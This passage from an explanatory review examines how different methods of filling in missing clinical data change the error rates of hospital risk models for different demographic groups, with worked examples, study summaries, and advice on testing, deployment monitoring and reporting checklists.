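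This seems to conflict with the simulation in which the best method changed with the mechanism. One likely reason is that Jeanselme and colleagues designed each mechanism to affect a single group, and also made the disease look different in that group. If missingness affects everyone in much the same way, the choice of method makes less difference. Real hospital data probably fall somewhere between these two designs.

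No method is consistently best, even when methods are compared only on the accuracy of imputed values. In the study of five neural networks by Muniz and colleagues, USGAN had the smallest difference between the sexes for cholesterol, with an average error of 2.35 for women and 2.10 for men, but it had the largest errors for both. SAITS had a wider gap but smaller errors, at 1.35 for women and 0.83 for men. For troponin I, a heart test, SAITS had larger errors for men (0.58) than for women (0.37), while GPVAE had nearly equal errors (0.62 for men and 0.64 for women). The confidence intervals are wide, so the exact order of the networks is uncertain.

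### When the choice of method matters

These comparisons suggest several conditions under which the choice of method is likely to affect a patient group. Researchers have tested most of these conditions only for patients as a whole, so much of what follows about groups is inference.

The amount of missing data limits how much the choice of method can matter. If the model's weights and cut-off stay fixed, changing the substitute value can change predictions only for patients whose result is missing. If 5% of the patients who die in group B have no lactate result, changing the substitute can move B's FNR by at most 5 percentage points. If 60% have none, the limit is 60 points. Retraining the model also changes the weights, so the limit is only approximate in practice. Digitale and colleagues found that the amount of missing data affected performance more than the mechanism did, but they did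 not test this separately by group.

Differences in missingness between groups also matter, though this has been tested directly only with simulated patients. In that test, the choice between MICE with and without group membership clearly changed the gap when only the minority had missing values, but not when only the majority did. In the intensive care data, Black patients had results for about as many different tests as other patients, yet the FNR gap still changed direction. If that change was more than chance, the choice of method can affect the gap even when groups have similar amounts of missing data.

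How heavily the model weights the incomplete variable should also matter. In the earlier lactate model, where the weight is 0.8, filling in 2.5 instead of 1.5 raises the predicted risk from 14% to 27%, which moves the patient above a 20% cut-off. With a weight of 0.05 and the same initial risk, the same change would raise the risk only to 15%. Auditing the gaps in a model's strongest predictors is therefore more useful than counting all its missing values.

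Researchers could run a simulation like the one in Wongyikul (2026) and compare the results by demographic group to test whether a stronger predictor makes the choice of method matter more for some patients than for others. That simulation starts with 8,245 cardiac patients who have complete data and removes values in 18 scenarios, which vary the type of variable, its relationship with the outcome and the share of values missing.

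Some evidence on how **model type** affects different groups comes from outside medicine, in *Still More Shades of Null*, where the results depended partly on the model. In the clinical studies above, Jeanselme and colleagues used only logistic regression and Siddappa and colleagues used only XGBoost, so neither study shows what would happen with another model. In the sepsis results, tree-based models flagged quite different patients when only the imputation changed.

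The threshold for flagging patients influences which of them a change of method can affect. In the sepsis study, carrying values forward and MAE disagreed more when the hospital could flag fewer patients. The two methods shared 47% of their lists when 5% of patients were flagged, 57% at 10% and 68% at 20%. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because longer lists overlap more even by chance. The researchers did not split these results by demographic group.

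Changing the decision threshold can also change the gap between groups, even when missing data are handled the same way. When Teeple and colleagues raised the threshold in the palliative care model from 30% to 50%, the false negative rate rose from 38.4% to 65.4% for white patients and from 43.3% to 69.5% for Black patients, so the gap narrowed slightly, from 4.9 to 4.1 percentage points. The gap between Hispanic and white patients narrowed from 21.9 to 15.9 points. A developer who compares two methods at different thresholds could therefore mistake the effect of the threshold for an effect of the method.

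Finally, a poor choice of method may harm a small group more because the model learns less about it, although none of these clinical comparisons varied group size to test this. A small group's results also vary more by chance, so a harmless choice can look harmful. A 10-point change in the FNR can come from two patients in a group with 20 deaths, but would take 150 in a group with 1,500, roughly the number of deaths among Black patients in the palliative care audit.

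## Running a group-by-group comparison on one's own model

In the published comparisons, the best method changed with the data, the group and the measure, so a developer has to test the candidate methods on their own patients. The comparison has six steps:

1. Fix the groups, the measures, the threshold for flagging patients and the smallest difference that matters.
2. Split the data by patient into training and test sets.
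3. Fit every imputation method on the training patients only.
4. Train the same kind of model under each method.
5. Score each group, and within it score patients with complete and incomplete records separately.
6. Resample the test patients to get intervals on the differences.

### What to fix before seeing any results

A developer who chooses the groups after seeing the results can find a grouping that makes almost any method look fair. Very small groups give estimates too imprecise to be useful, but merging them can hide problems. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) describes an analysis in which researchers had to combine everyone who was neither white nor Black into one group. The model probably performed differently for different people within that group, but the combined estimate hid those differences.

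The main measure to compare across groups should depend on how the hospital uses the prediction. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, discuss three cases. If a score decides who gets extra support after leaving hospital, a missed patient goes without help while a false alarm only wastes some support, so the false negative rate (FNR) matters most. For sepsis alerts, they recommend comparing missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, because staff learn to ignore alarms when there are too many. A mortality score can also prompt conversations about limiting treatment, so a false alarm can harm the patient directly, and the false positive rate needs attention too.

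The developer should also decide how large a difference has to be before it matters. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance for software that helps insurers decide whether to approve treatment. They treated a difference as negligible if its whole 95% interval lay within the margin, meaningful if the whole interval lay outside it, and inconclusive otherwise. A margin for missed deaths might need to be smaller.

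### Building the models

When people have several visits, splitting the data by patient keeps each person's visits in the same set. If the developer instead assigns 70% of visits to the training set at random, a patient with two visits has a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) of having one in each set. The model can then rely partly on patterns specific to that patient, which would make it look more accurate than it is for groups whose members return more often.

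Everything the developer calculates from the data, including medians, imputation regressions and the choice of predictors, should come from the training set alone. MICE makes this rule easy to break because it usually runs on one combined table. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* blanked the test patients' true labels, then pooled those patients with the training patients. Blanking keeps the labels out of the model, but pooling still causes the milder leak described earlier. The developer can avoid that leak by storing the regressions from the training set and applying them to the test patients.

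The models should differ only in how they handle missing data. They should use the same patients, predictors, algorithm and tuning procedure, though the tuned settings may differ. Jeanselme and colleagues, for example, set aside 10% of patients to choose the strength of a penalty on extreme weights. If the algorithm involves chance, the developer should train each version with several random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance alone.

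The threshold should match how the hospital uses the model. If the hospital has a fixed number of priority beds, it should compare methods of handling missing data with each one set to flag the same number of patients. If it acts on a fixed risk, such as 20%, it should use that threshold for every method and also count the false alarms.

### Reading the scores

The table shows an invented comparison of two methods on a test set with 480 deaths.

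| Patients who died | Deaths | Missed with method 1 | Missed with method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, complete records | 280 | 56 (20%) | 60 (21%) |
| Group A, incomplete records | 120 | 24 (20%) | 60 (50%) |
| Group A, all | 400 | 80 (20%) | 120 (30%) |
| Group B, complete records | 30 | 9 (30%) | 9 (30%) |
| Group B, incomplete records | 50 | 17 (34%) | 23 (46%) |
| Group B, all | 80 | 26 (32.5%) | 32 (40%) |

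The FNR gap between groups A and B is 12.5 points with method 1 and 10 points with method 2. A developer who looked only at the gap would pick method 2, even though it misses 46 more deaths than method 1, six of them in group B. The report therefore has to include each group's FNR.

The separate rows show that, with either method, the share of deaths the model misses is about 10 percentage points higher in B than in A, even among patients with complete records. These patients have no missing values to fill in, so another imputation method is unlikely to remove that part of the gap. It probably comes from differences in illness, or from predictors that work less well in B.

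Error rates alone don't explain a gap, so the developer also needs each group's AUC and calibration. If one method lowers B's AUC, it has lost information that separates sick patients from healthy ones in B. If B's AUC holds steady but its predicted risks are too low, recalibration may help because the ranking is intact. If AUC and calibration are both fine and B still has a higher FNR, its deaths may occur among lower-risk patients, as in group C in the first section.

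Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check that last explanation. The developer reweights the comparison patients so that some characteristic, such as predicted risk, is distributed as it is in the group in question, and then compares performance again. Group C had 500 patients at 5% risk and 100 at 20%, while group A had 400 at 5%, 100 at 20% and 100 at 40%. Giving A's patients weights of 1.25, 1 and 0 makes A's mix match C's. The reweighted A has 45 deaths, of which the model misses 25, so its FNR is 56%, the same as C's. The difference in risk therefore accounts for the whole gap. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a model that fits the data badly can still pass this check.

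When two methods flag different numbers of patients, net benefit can compare them by putting caught deaths and false alarms on one scale. At a 20% threshold, a hospital in effect accepts four false alarms for each death it catches, so each false alarm counts as −0.25. If method 1 catches six more deaths in group B than method 2 and raises 10 more false alarms, it is better by 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. If it raised 30 more false alarms instead of 10, it would be worse by 1.5.

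### How much a small group can show

The FNR depends only on patients who have the outcome, so a group's effective sample size is its number of deaths. In the table, group B has 80 deaths and an FNR of 40% with method 2. The 95% interval is

40% ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 80) = 40% ± 11 points

so the true FNR could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 51%.

Comparing two methods on the same patients is more precise than comparing them on different patients, because most patients get the same result from both methods. Suppose method 1 catches 9 deaths in group B that method 2 misses, and method 2 catches 3 that method 1 misses. The other 68 deaths don't help to separate the methods. The difference in sensitivity is 6 / 80, or 7.5 percentage points. If the methods were equally good, each of the 12 deaths that only one method caught would be equally likely to have been caught by either. The chance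 of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would then be 598 / 4,096, so p is about 0.15.

The interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 16 points. It would have been nearly twice as wide if the developer had tested each method on a different set of 80 deaths. Even the narrower interval is too wide to choose between the methods, since it includes both no difference and a very large one. With 160 deaths and a split of 18 to 6, p would be 0.02. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the observed size, the developer would need about 210 deaths in group B, or about 3,000 patients if 7% of them die. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives guidance on such calculations when the groups differ in size.

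A resampling procedure called the bootstrap gives intervals for any measure, including AUC and calibration:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test set.
2. Score both methods on this sample and record the difference between them in each group, and the change in the gap.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the recorded differences.

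Each sample should be drawn by patient, with all of a patient's visits included, and both methods must be evaluated on the same samples. Like the intervals in the intensive care study, the resulting intervals leave out the uncertainty from training. Teeple and colleagues included it by refitting their models on resampled training data, but they used only 50 resamples, so each end of an interval depended on one or two of them.

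The developer should also keep the sign of each change. To compare racial groups, Teeple and colleagues subtracted the size of the change in one group from its size in the other. This did not distort the comparison of FNR for hospital admissions, because FNR fell in both groups. But if a method lowered FNR by 5 points in one group and raised it by 5 points in the other, the same formula would give zero despite these opposite effects.

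A gap between groups may fail to reach statistical significance only because a group is too small. Roy and colleagues tested this on synthetic data for 16 diseases and 15 patient characteristics, such as race, income and housing. For each characteristic, they counted the diseases that showed a significant gap. The rank correlation between this count and the size of the gap was 0.56. It rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one that the data could have detected. Whether a gap is significant therefore depends partly on the size of the group.

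Statistical models can estimate performance in small groups more precisely by also using data from the other groups. *Model-based metrics* (2021) takes this approach to measures such as AUC and false positive rate. It requires an extra assumption about how the groups resemble one another, which is hard to check in the small groups where the method is needed.

### Patients with no recorded race or ethnicity

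A developer can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to each one. About 15% of records in England's emergency care dataset have no valid ethnicity, according to *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records*. Most of these contain the permitted entries "Not Known" or "Not Stated", so a search for blank fields would miss them. In the insurance study, Selvaraj and colleagues could find race for only 920 of 7,166 cases.

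Patients whose group isn't recorded often differ from the rest. In the Atlanta study of children with staph infections, 30% had no recorded ethnicity. These children were more likely to have public insurance, and on average 57% of the residents in their neighbourhoods were Black, compared with 35% for the other children.

The developer can drop patients with no group label, put them in a separate "unknown" group or estimate their labels. Suppose group A has 400 deaths and group B has 100, and 40 of the deaths in each group have no label. In group A, the model misses 30% of the labelled deaths and 50% of the unlabelled ones. In group B, it misses 40% and 65%. An imputation method labels all of A's unlabelled patients correctly but assigns half of B's to A.

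| Treatment of unlabelled patients | FNR, group A | FNR, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels (unknown in practice) | 32% | 50% | 18 points |
| Drop them | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Separate "unknown" group, FNR 57.5% | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Impute the label | 34% | 46% | 13 points |

Dropping patients without a group label hides almost half of the gap between A and B. Putting them in a separate group gives the same gap as dropping them, but shows that the model does worst for them. Imputing their labels recovers part of the hidden gap, but it places some of B's patients in A, which makes the groups look more alike.

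Real methods can perform worse than this one. In the Atlanta study, the four methods identified only 16% to 33% of the Hispanic children, but overall accuracy for ethnicity still reached 91% because most children were not Hispanic. The methods identified at most 10% of children whose race was neither Black nor White. The researchers could test the methods only on children with a recorded label, who differed from those without one.

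Using probabilities of group membership avoids assigning each patient to one group. A common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates these probabilities from a person's surname and neighbourhood. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, calculate a group's FNR by weighting each patient by their probability of belonging to it. A patient who died and has a 70% probability of being Black adds 0.7 to the Black group's deaths, and 0.7 to its missed deaths if the model failed to predict the death.

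Wastvedt and colleagues proved that the error in the resulting FNR is, with enough data,

[F(1 − F′)e₁ − F′(1 − F)e₂] / s

where F is the FNR for all patients, F′ is the group's estimated FNR and s is the group's share of deaths. The other two terms are the average error in the group probabilities among missed deaths (e₁) and among caught deaths (e₂).

For example, a model might miss 400 of 1,000 deaths. Group B has 200 of the deaths, and the model misses 106 of them, a false negative rate (FNR) of 53%. If the probabilities of belonging to B are 3 points too low on average among missed deaths and correct among caught ones, the estimate counts 12 too few missed deaths in B (3% of 400). B then appears to have 94 missed deaths and 94 caught ones, for an FNR of 50%. Nobody can measure these average errors, e₁ and e₂, without the true group labels, so Wastvedt and colleagues recommend trying a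 range of values and reporting how much the FNR changes.

The range should be wider for some groups than for others. BISG separates members from non-members with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95 for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian American or Pacific Islander people, but only 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indian and Alaska Native people. In most of the simulations by Wastvedt and colleagues, chance variation mattered more than errors in the probabilities, so better labels won't make a comparison based on very few deaths reliable.

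A developer who cannot estimate the missing group labels can still calculate limits on a group's FNR. In the example, the model misses 46 of the 80 unlabelled deaths. B's FNR would be 66% if all 46 belonged to B and none of the other 34 did, and 26% if all 34 belonged to B and none of the 46 did. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) narrows such limits by combining separate datasets that each hold part of the information.

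### Varying the MNAR assumption

If doctors keep ordering tests as they do now, the test set shows how each method will perform, whatever the type of missingness, because the hospital knows who died. The assumption about missing values matters when the developer wants to know how the model would perform with fuller data, for example if the hospital began testing everyone. Jeanselme and colleagues draw the same distinction, advising developers to use the comparison to choose a method if the missingness will stay the same, and to judge how uncertain the fairness results are if it will change.

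To estimate how the model would perform with fuller data, the developer imputes plausible results for tests that were not done. This imputation can use the outcome, because the aim is to reconstruct the missing results, not imitate a live prediction. The developer then shifts one group's imputed values, as described in the section on multiple imputation, until the conclusion changes.

The earlier lactate model flags patients whose lactate is above about 2. Suppose 80 patients in group B died. Fifty of them had a recorded lactate, and the model missed 14 of those. The other 30 had imputed lactates of 1.2 (6 patients), 1.6 (6), 1.9 (6) and 2.8 (12). Group A's false negative rate is 30%.

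| Added to B's imputed lactates | Missed among the 30 | FNR, group B | Gap with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 18 | 40% | 10 points |
| 0 | 18 | 40% | 10 points |
| +0.2 | 12 | 32.5% | 2.5 points |
| +0.5 | 6 | 25% | −5 points |
| +1 | 0 | 17.5% | −12.5 points |

With no shift added to the imputed lactates, the model seems to miss more deaths in group B. The conclusion reverses if the true lactates are between 0.2 and 0.5 higher than the imputed ones. The developer can ask clinicians whether untested patients could plausibly have lactates 0.5 higher than otherwise similar tested patients. If so, the developer can't say which group the model would serve better after the change in testing.

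The death rate among untested patients gives a rough first estimate of the shift. Suppose the live model fills in a lactate of 1.5 for these patients, which gives a predicted risk of 14%, but 20% of B's untested patients die. A lactate of about 2 would have given a predicted risk of 20%, which suggests a shift of 0.5. That shift could be too large, because signs that doctors don't record, such as mottled skin, may raise the risk of death even at the same lactate.

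### Choosing the smallest gap

If a developer tries many methods and keeps the one with the smallest observed gap, that small gap will often be due to luck. Suppose ten methods all have a true FNR gap of 5 points, and chance shifts each measured gap with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the measurements were independent, at least one method would have a 64% chance of showing a gap of less than 1 point in either direction. The chance is lower in practice because the methods are tested on the same patients and their errors tend to be correlated, but the chosen method's measured gap will still usually be smaller than its true gap.

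Comparing five methods on three measures, with three ways of grouping patients, already gives 45 gaps. It helps to name one main measure and one default method in advance, and to switch only if another method beats the default by more than the margin. The developer can search for a method in a separate validation set, then use the test set once to check the chosen one. Roy and colleagues also use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps a developer reports as real.

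### When the gap persists

If a gap remains with every method, the usual suggestion is to collect more data. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using intensive care records from 12 US hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400. They then added 1,000 more patients, either from the same hospital or from one of the others, and measured the change in accuracy for White patients, Black patients and everyone else.

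Adding data improved accuracy for some groups and reduced it for others. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy for White and Black patients but reduced it for nearly every version of the "Other" group. At another, accuracy for Black patients sometimes fell considerably, even when the new patients came from the same hospital. With logistic regression, the researchers couldn't use a group's share of the added data, its number of added patients or those patients' similarity to the hospital's own to predict which additions would help that group.

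Tan and colleagues then added recalibration with isotonic regression, which replaces each predicted risk with the outcome rate seen at that level of prediction, while ensuring that a higher prediction never gets a lower rate. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, middle and worst choices of added data.

| Group | Best | Best, recalibrated | Median | Median, recalibrated | Worst | Worst, recalibrated |
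|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | +2.3 | +2.8 | +0.7 | +2.2 | −3.4 | +1.2 |
| Black | +4.2 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.5 | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Other | +6.1 | +8.7 | +1.2 | +0.1 | −3.4 | −13.0 |

The paper concludes that combining the two steps improves the worst-case results, but its figures support this only for White patients. For Black patients and the "Other" group, the worst case was worse with recalibration, although the uncertainty is large. One likely reason is that the researchers fitted the recalibration on 200 patients from all groups together, and at most of the hospitals most of these patients were White.

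The gains in the "best" columns are also overstated because they come from picking the best result afterwards, the error described above. Some groups were tiny. One hospital had 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would contain about seven. Accuracy is also a weak measure for rare outcomes, since a model that never predicts death is 93% accurate if 7% of patients die.

Recalibrating each group separately helps when the group's predicted risks are wrong. In the first section's example, doubling group B's halved risks would bring its FNR from 50% back to 25%, but recalibration would not help group C, whose risks were already right. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, group-by-group recalibration improved calibration but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19 of 48 runs. Setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed it in all 48. However, separate thresholds can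 give two patients with the same predicted risk different care because of their group. They can also close a gap by making results worse for the better-off group without improving them for the other.

The rows for complete and incomplete records help the developer decide what to try first. If most of the gap is among patients with missing results, the most direct remedy is to collect those results or find other predictors for the same patients. If the gap is as large among patients with complete records, the developer should check each group's calibration and mix of risks before spending more time on imputation.

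## Choosing a method, putting it into use and reporting it

Comparing methods on old records predicts how they will affect patients only if the hospital handles missing values the way the developer did in the comparison. The developer therefore needs to decide early what will happen when a patient at the hospital is missing a result.

### Withholding the prediction or filling the gap

The hospital can withhold the prediction until staff have recorded every predictor, or it can let the software deal with the gap.

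Withholding predictions when a required result is missing can hide a difference between groups. Suppose that, among patients with complete records, the model fails to flag 25% of those who die in both group A and group B. Among all patients who die, 10% of A and 30% of B lack a required result, so they get no prediction and the hospital can't flag them. In total, it misses 32.5% of A's deaths and 47.5% of B's. A paper that calculated the false negative rate (FNR) only among patients with a prediction would report 25% for both groups.

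Withholding a prediction makes more sense when staff can respond by quickly getting the missing test result. It makes little sense when the missing information is a family history that the patient doesn't know.

### Matching development, testing and use

Tsvetanova and colleagues studied how missing data should be handled in development and testing, depending on how the model will be used. They ran 600 simulated scenarios, each with 100,000 patients for building the model and 100,000 for testing it. The model had two predictors, and 10%, 20% or 50% of patients lacked a value for one of them. The reason values were missing could differ between the two sets.

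If the hospital will require every value when it uses the model, the researchers recommend building and testing the model on complete data, or on data completed by multiple imputation that includes the outcome. Including the outcome isn't data leakage here, because the hospital won't impute anything and the test is meant to show how the model performs on complete records.

This advice failed when a value's absence depended on the value itself, because no method of filling in the test data then gave an unbiased estimate of performance on complete records. If doctors order a test because of the illness they suspect, a developer can't be sure from old records how well the model will work once every patient has the test. Testing every patient during a trial period would show how well it works.

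If the software will handle missing values, the researchers recommend the same method for development, testing and use. Matching the methods does best partly by definition, because the researchers measured a test's bias against the result under the hospital's own method. The more informative result is that no other method reliably kept the bias small. For example, when the hospital used regression imputation, testing with multiple imputation that included the outcome caused only a small bias, but testing with mean imputation or complete cases caused more.

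The bias in the test results depended mainly on how the researchers filled gaps in the test data, and much less on how they had built the model. A hospital evaluating someone else's model should therefore fill gaps in its test data exactly as its own software will, even if the developer used another method.

The researchers also used records of 6,600 patients who had lung surgery, 204 of whom died within 90 days. If a hospital planned to use regression or multiple imputation, testing with either one gave similar results, but testing with mean imputation, complete cases or pattern submodels gave quite different ones. The registry had already removed every variable with more than 20% of values missing, so the differences could be larger in data with more missing values.

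Neither part of the study compared demographic groups, but the earlier example of median substitution shows how a mismatch between testing and use could hide a difference between them. The model in that example misses 51% of deaths in both groups when the data are complete. When the hospital replaces missing values with the median, the model misses 61% in A and 71% in B. Multiple imputation is meant to recover the results that complete data would give. If it succeeded, the developer would report 51% for both groups, and the 10-point difference would appear only after launch. According to Tsvetanova and colleagues, published studies frequently pair multiple imputation in testing with mean imputation in use.

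QRISK has this mismatch. Its developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, which suits patients with complete records, but the tool fills gaps with means or most common values to give everyone a prediction. Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest that such a tool would ideally have two models, one for complete records and one for incomplete ones. The second model would then be used more often for the group with more missing data, so the developer would need to check how well it works for them.

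### Filling gaps for one patient at a time

When the software makes a prediction, it has one patient's record and no outcome. Standard MICE programs are designed for a whole table of patients, and *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* reports that few packages can apply an imputation model fitted on earlier patients to new ones. Some other methods need immediate access to similar patients' records, which makes them unsuitable for routine care, according to an abstract in the conference collection *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020*.

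Staff can't always supply a missing value. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a tool that calculated the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery while the patient was under anaesthetic, when it was too late for the doctor to complete the record.

The practical options differ in what the hospital has to store. The table shows what each option requires it to store for the 67 laboratory tests in the intensive care model.

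| Method | What the hospital stores | Difficulty in use |
|---|---|---|
| Median substitution | 67 medians | Ignores the rest of the patient's record |
| Separate regressions | 67 regressions with 67 coefficients each | Each regression needs the other 66 results, and some of those are missing too |
| Joint normal model | 67 means and 2,278 variances and covariances | Assumes that the results, perhaps after a transformation, follow a normal distribution |
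| Pattern submodels | A model for each combination of available tests | A new patient may have a combination that nobody in the training data had |

The joint normal model gets around the problem of several missing results because it can estimate any set of missing values from any set of recorded ones. With one recorded value, the formula is

estimated value = its mean + r × its standard deviation × z

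where r is the correlation between the two tests and z is how many standard deviations the recorded value lies above its own mean. Suppose lactate has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and its correlation with creatinine is 0.5. A patient whose creatinine is 2 standard deviations above average gets an estimated lactate of 2 + 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 3. In the earlier lactate model, that gives a risk of 35%, compared with 20% if the software fills in the mean.

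The stored means and correlations come mostly from the majority group, so the estimates can be wrong for a small group in which creatinine and lactate are related differently.

Software can also make several random draws from stored imputation models. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, proposes giving doctors the average and range of the predicted risks from these draws.

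A range shows the uncertainty caused by missing data, but doctors may not find it helpful. In *The use of imputation in clinical decision support systems* (2024), clinicians were uncomfortable with cardiovascular risks based on imputed values and considered the intervals too wide for reliable decisions. If doctors ignore predictions that rely on imputation, they will ignore predictions more often for the group with more missing values, however accurate those predictions are.

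### Results from cardiovascular models

Several research teams have tested these methods on models of cardiovascular risk, using them as a clinic would. *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice* (Nijman, Hoogland and colleagues, 2021) compared mean imputation with a joint normal model in two groups of patients.

| Measure | Mean imputation | Joint normal model |
|---|---|---|
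| Average squared error in the model's underlying score | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| AUC (c-index) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Calibration slope (ideal value 1) | 0.92 | 1.01 |

A calibration slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The joint model worked best when it also used information that the prediction model did not include. In a related paper, *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values improved the application of prediction models*, Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues (2021) found that the joint model and a regression-based alternative were particularly useful when a patient was missing values for several predictors.

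Berkelmans, Read and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Population median imputation was noninferior to complex approaches for imputing missing values*. They compared five methods, including median imputation, imputation from the patient's other data and two kinds of submodel, in 419,533 people from a Swedish diabetes registry and 226,953 from a Scottish one. The AUC was about 0.82 in Sweden and 0.74 in Scotland with every method. The methods differed only when the researchers deleted age, the most important predictor, for some patients.

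These results can be reconciled. The joint model's AUC was only 0.02 higher, and clinics nearly always know a patient's age. If the missing predictors add little information beyond age, estimating them crudely does little harm. The result may not apply to intensive care, where the tests that doctors order selectively can be the strongest predictors.

An unchanged overall AUC also doesn't mean that results are unchanged for each demographic group, as the intensive care data showed. A developer who wants to fill in missing values with medians because of the diabetes result should still compare results for each group.

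### How fairness can change after launch

After the hospital starts using the model, conditions can stop matching those in testing. Tsvetanova and colleagues give the example of developers discovering that a rarely recorded predictor is important, so staff make more effort to record it.

If that effort reaches one group more than another, the gap between groups changes even though the model doesn't. In the example of median substitution, 20 of A's seriously ill patients and 40 of B's have no lactate result. Suppose staff start testing more on the wards that mainly treat group A, and 10 of A's 20 untested patients now get a result. A's FNR falls from 61% to 56%, and the gap grows from 10 to 15 percentage points.

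So far no one in B is worse off. But suppose the hospital has 140 priority beds, exactly enough for the patients it flagged before. If it allocates them at random among the 150 patients who now qualify, B's FNR rises by about 2 percentage points.

A new hospital may also test differently from the one that supplied the stored values. Suppose untested patients at the first hospital are mostly well, so a lactate of 1.5 is a reasonable guess for them. At the second hospital, the laboratory closes at night, so the untested patients include many seriously ill people who arrived after it closed. The stored value makes these people look healthy, and this mostly affects whichever group tends to arrive at night.

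Nijman and colleagues found that calibration got worse when the imputation model came from a different group of patients, although the AUC stayed similar. They recommend updating imputation models for new settings and for subpopulations. The developer should retest the prediction model with the updated imputation before the hospital switches, because changing only the stored imputation values can create a new mismatch. Models that use missingness as a predictor need even more care because they rely directly on doctors' test-ordering habits.

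A developer can look for such changes before launch by training the model on earlier patients and testing it on later ones, as *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* did. After launch, the hospital can track a few figures for each group and site.

| What to track | What a change could mean |
|---|---|
| Share of patients with each important predictor recorded | Doctors order the test more or less often |
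| Age of the latest result at the time of prediction | Staff repeat the test more or less often |
| Share of patients who get no prediction | More patients lack a required value |
| Outcome rate among patients with filled-in values, compared with their predicted risk | The filled-in values no longer suit these patients |
| FNR and calibration | The model works better or worse for the group |

The first three figures give the earliest warning because they don't depend on the outcome. Suppose a hospital sees 300 patients from group B a month, and 60% usually have a lactate result. The monthly share varies by about 3 percentage points by chance, so a fall to 50% would be noticeable within a month. If 7% of these patients die, the hospital has only 21 deaths a month from which to calculate B's FNR. An FNR of 40% would then vary by about 11 points by chance, and the hospital would need about 100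 deaths, or nearly five months of data, to detect a 10-point rise with any confidence.

The FNR after launch can also mislead because the model may be preventing some deaths. Suppose 100 patients in a group would die without priority care and the model flags 60 of them, so its FNR is 40%. If priority care saves 20 of the 60, the hospital records 80 deaths. The model missed 40 of these, so the FNR appears to be 50%. The model can therefore look worse for the group that benefits most from it. Comparing the FNR with the number of patients flagged and their survival helps to avoid this mistake.

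### How rarely researchers examine the question

Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025), in *Machine Learning and Public Health*, reviewed 35 Dutch public health studies published between 2021 and early 2025. Two reviewers scored each study from 0 (absent) to 3 (extensive) on ten questions about bias.

Missing data and sampling got the highest average score, 1.64. Of the 35 studies, 23 described them in moderate or extensive detail, nine gave minimal information and three gave none. Median substitution and multiple imputation were both common. But few studies assessed how imputation affected the model's performance, and none discussed whether missing data or exclusions disproportionately affected particular groups.

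The other scores help to explain this. Thirty studies did not mention sensitive attributes such as ethnicity or disability, and 31 did not mention fairness. The average fairness score was 0.06.

Altamirano and colleagues rate the missing-data question "low risk", which could mislead a reader because a clear description of the method improves the score even if nobody checked how the method affects different groups.

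The sample is small and came from the first 100 results of each of two Google Scholar searches. It left out studies that focused on clinical decisions, so reporting on hospital models could be better or worse. The result is still consistent with the few group comparisons of methods that exist for clinical data.

### What the reporting and appraisal tools ask

Two tools cover parts of the problem. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives authors a checklist of 27 main items to report about a prediction model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps readers judge a model's quality and whether its reported performance is likely to be biased, using 16 questions about development and 18 about evaluation.

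The third, *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* (Siddique, Evans and colleagues, 2023), adds ten questions about race and ethnicity to the original 2019 version of PROBAST.

| Subject | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI | Equity extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of missing data | How the authors handled it, and why they omitted any data | Whether the analysis handled participants with missing data appropriately | No separate question |
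| Missing data by group | The amount of missing data, and any differences across key demographic groups | No separate question | Whether the authors reported differences between racial and ethnic groups |
| Exclusions | The flow of participants through the study | Whether inclusions and exclusions left a representative dataset | Whether the racial and ethnic mix resembled that of the target population |
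| Use of the model | How to handle poor-quality or unavailable inputs | Whether the predictors would be available at the time of use | No separate question |
| Performance by group | Estimates with confidence intervals for key subgroups | Whether the authors evaluated performance appropriately | Whether the authors evaluated performance in each group, and how it compared |

TRIPOD+AI is the most comprehensive, but it sets only a minimum for reporting and doesn't tell developers which methods to use. Authors could complete every item without comparing two ways of handling missing data. The item on unavailable inputs is especially useful because the answer shows whether the model was tested the way it will be used. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a system for scoring how completely a paper follows the checklist.

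The PROBAST+AI questions in the table do not mention demographic groups. The tool's guidance on answering the questions covers fairness, but a reviewer who reads only the questions could overlook it. Reviewers should therefore ask whether "participants with missing data" were handled appropriately in each group.

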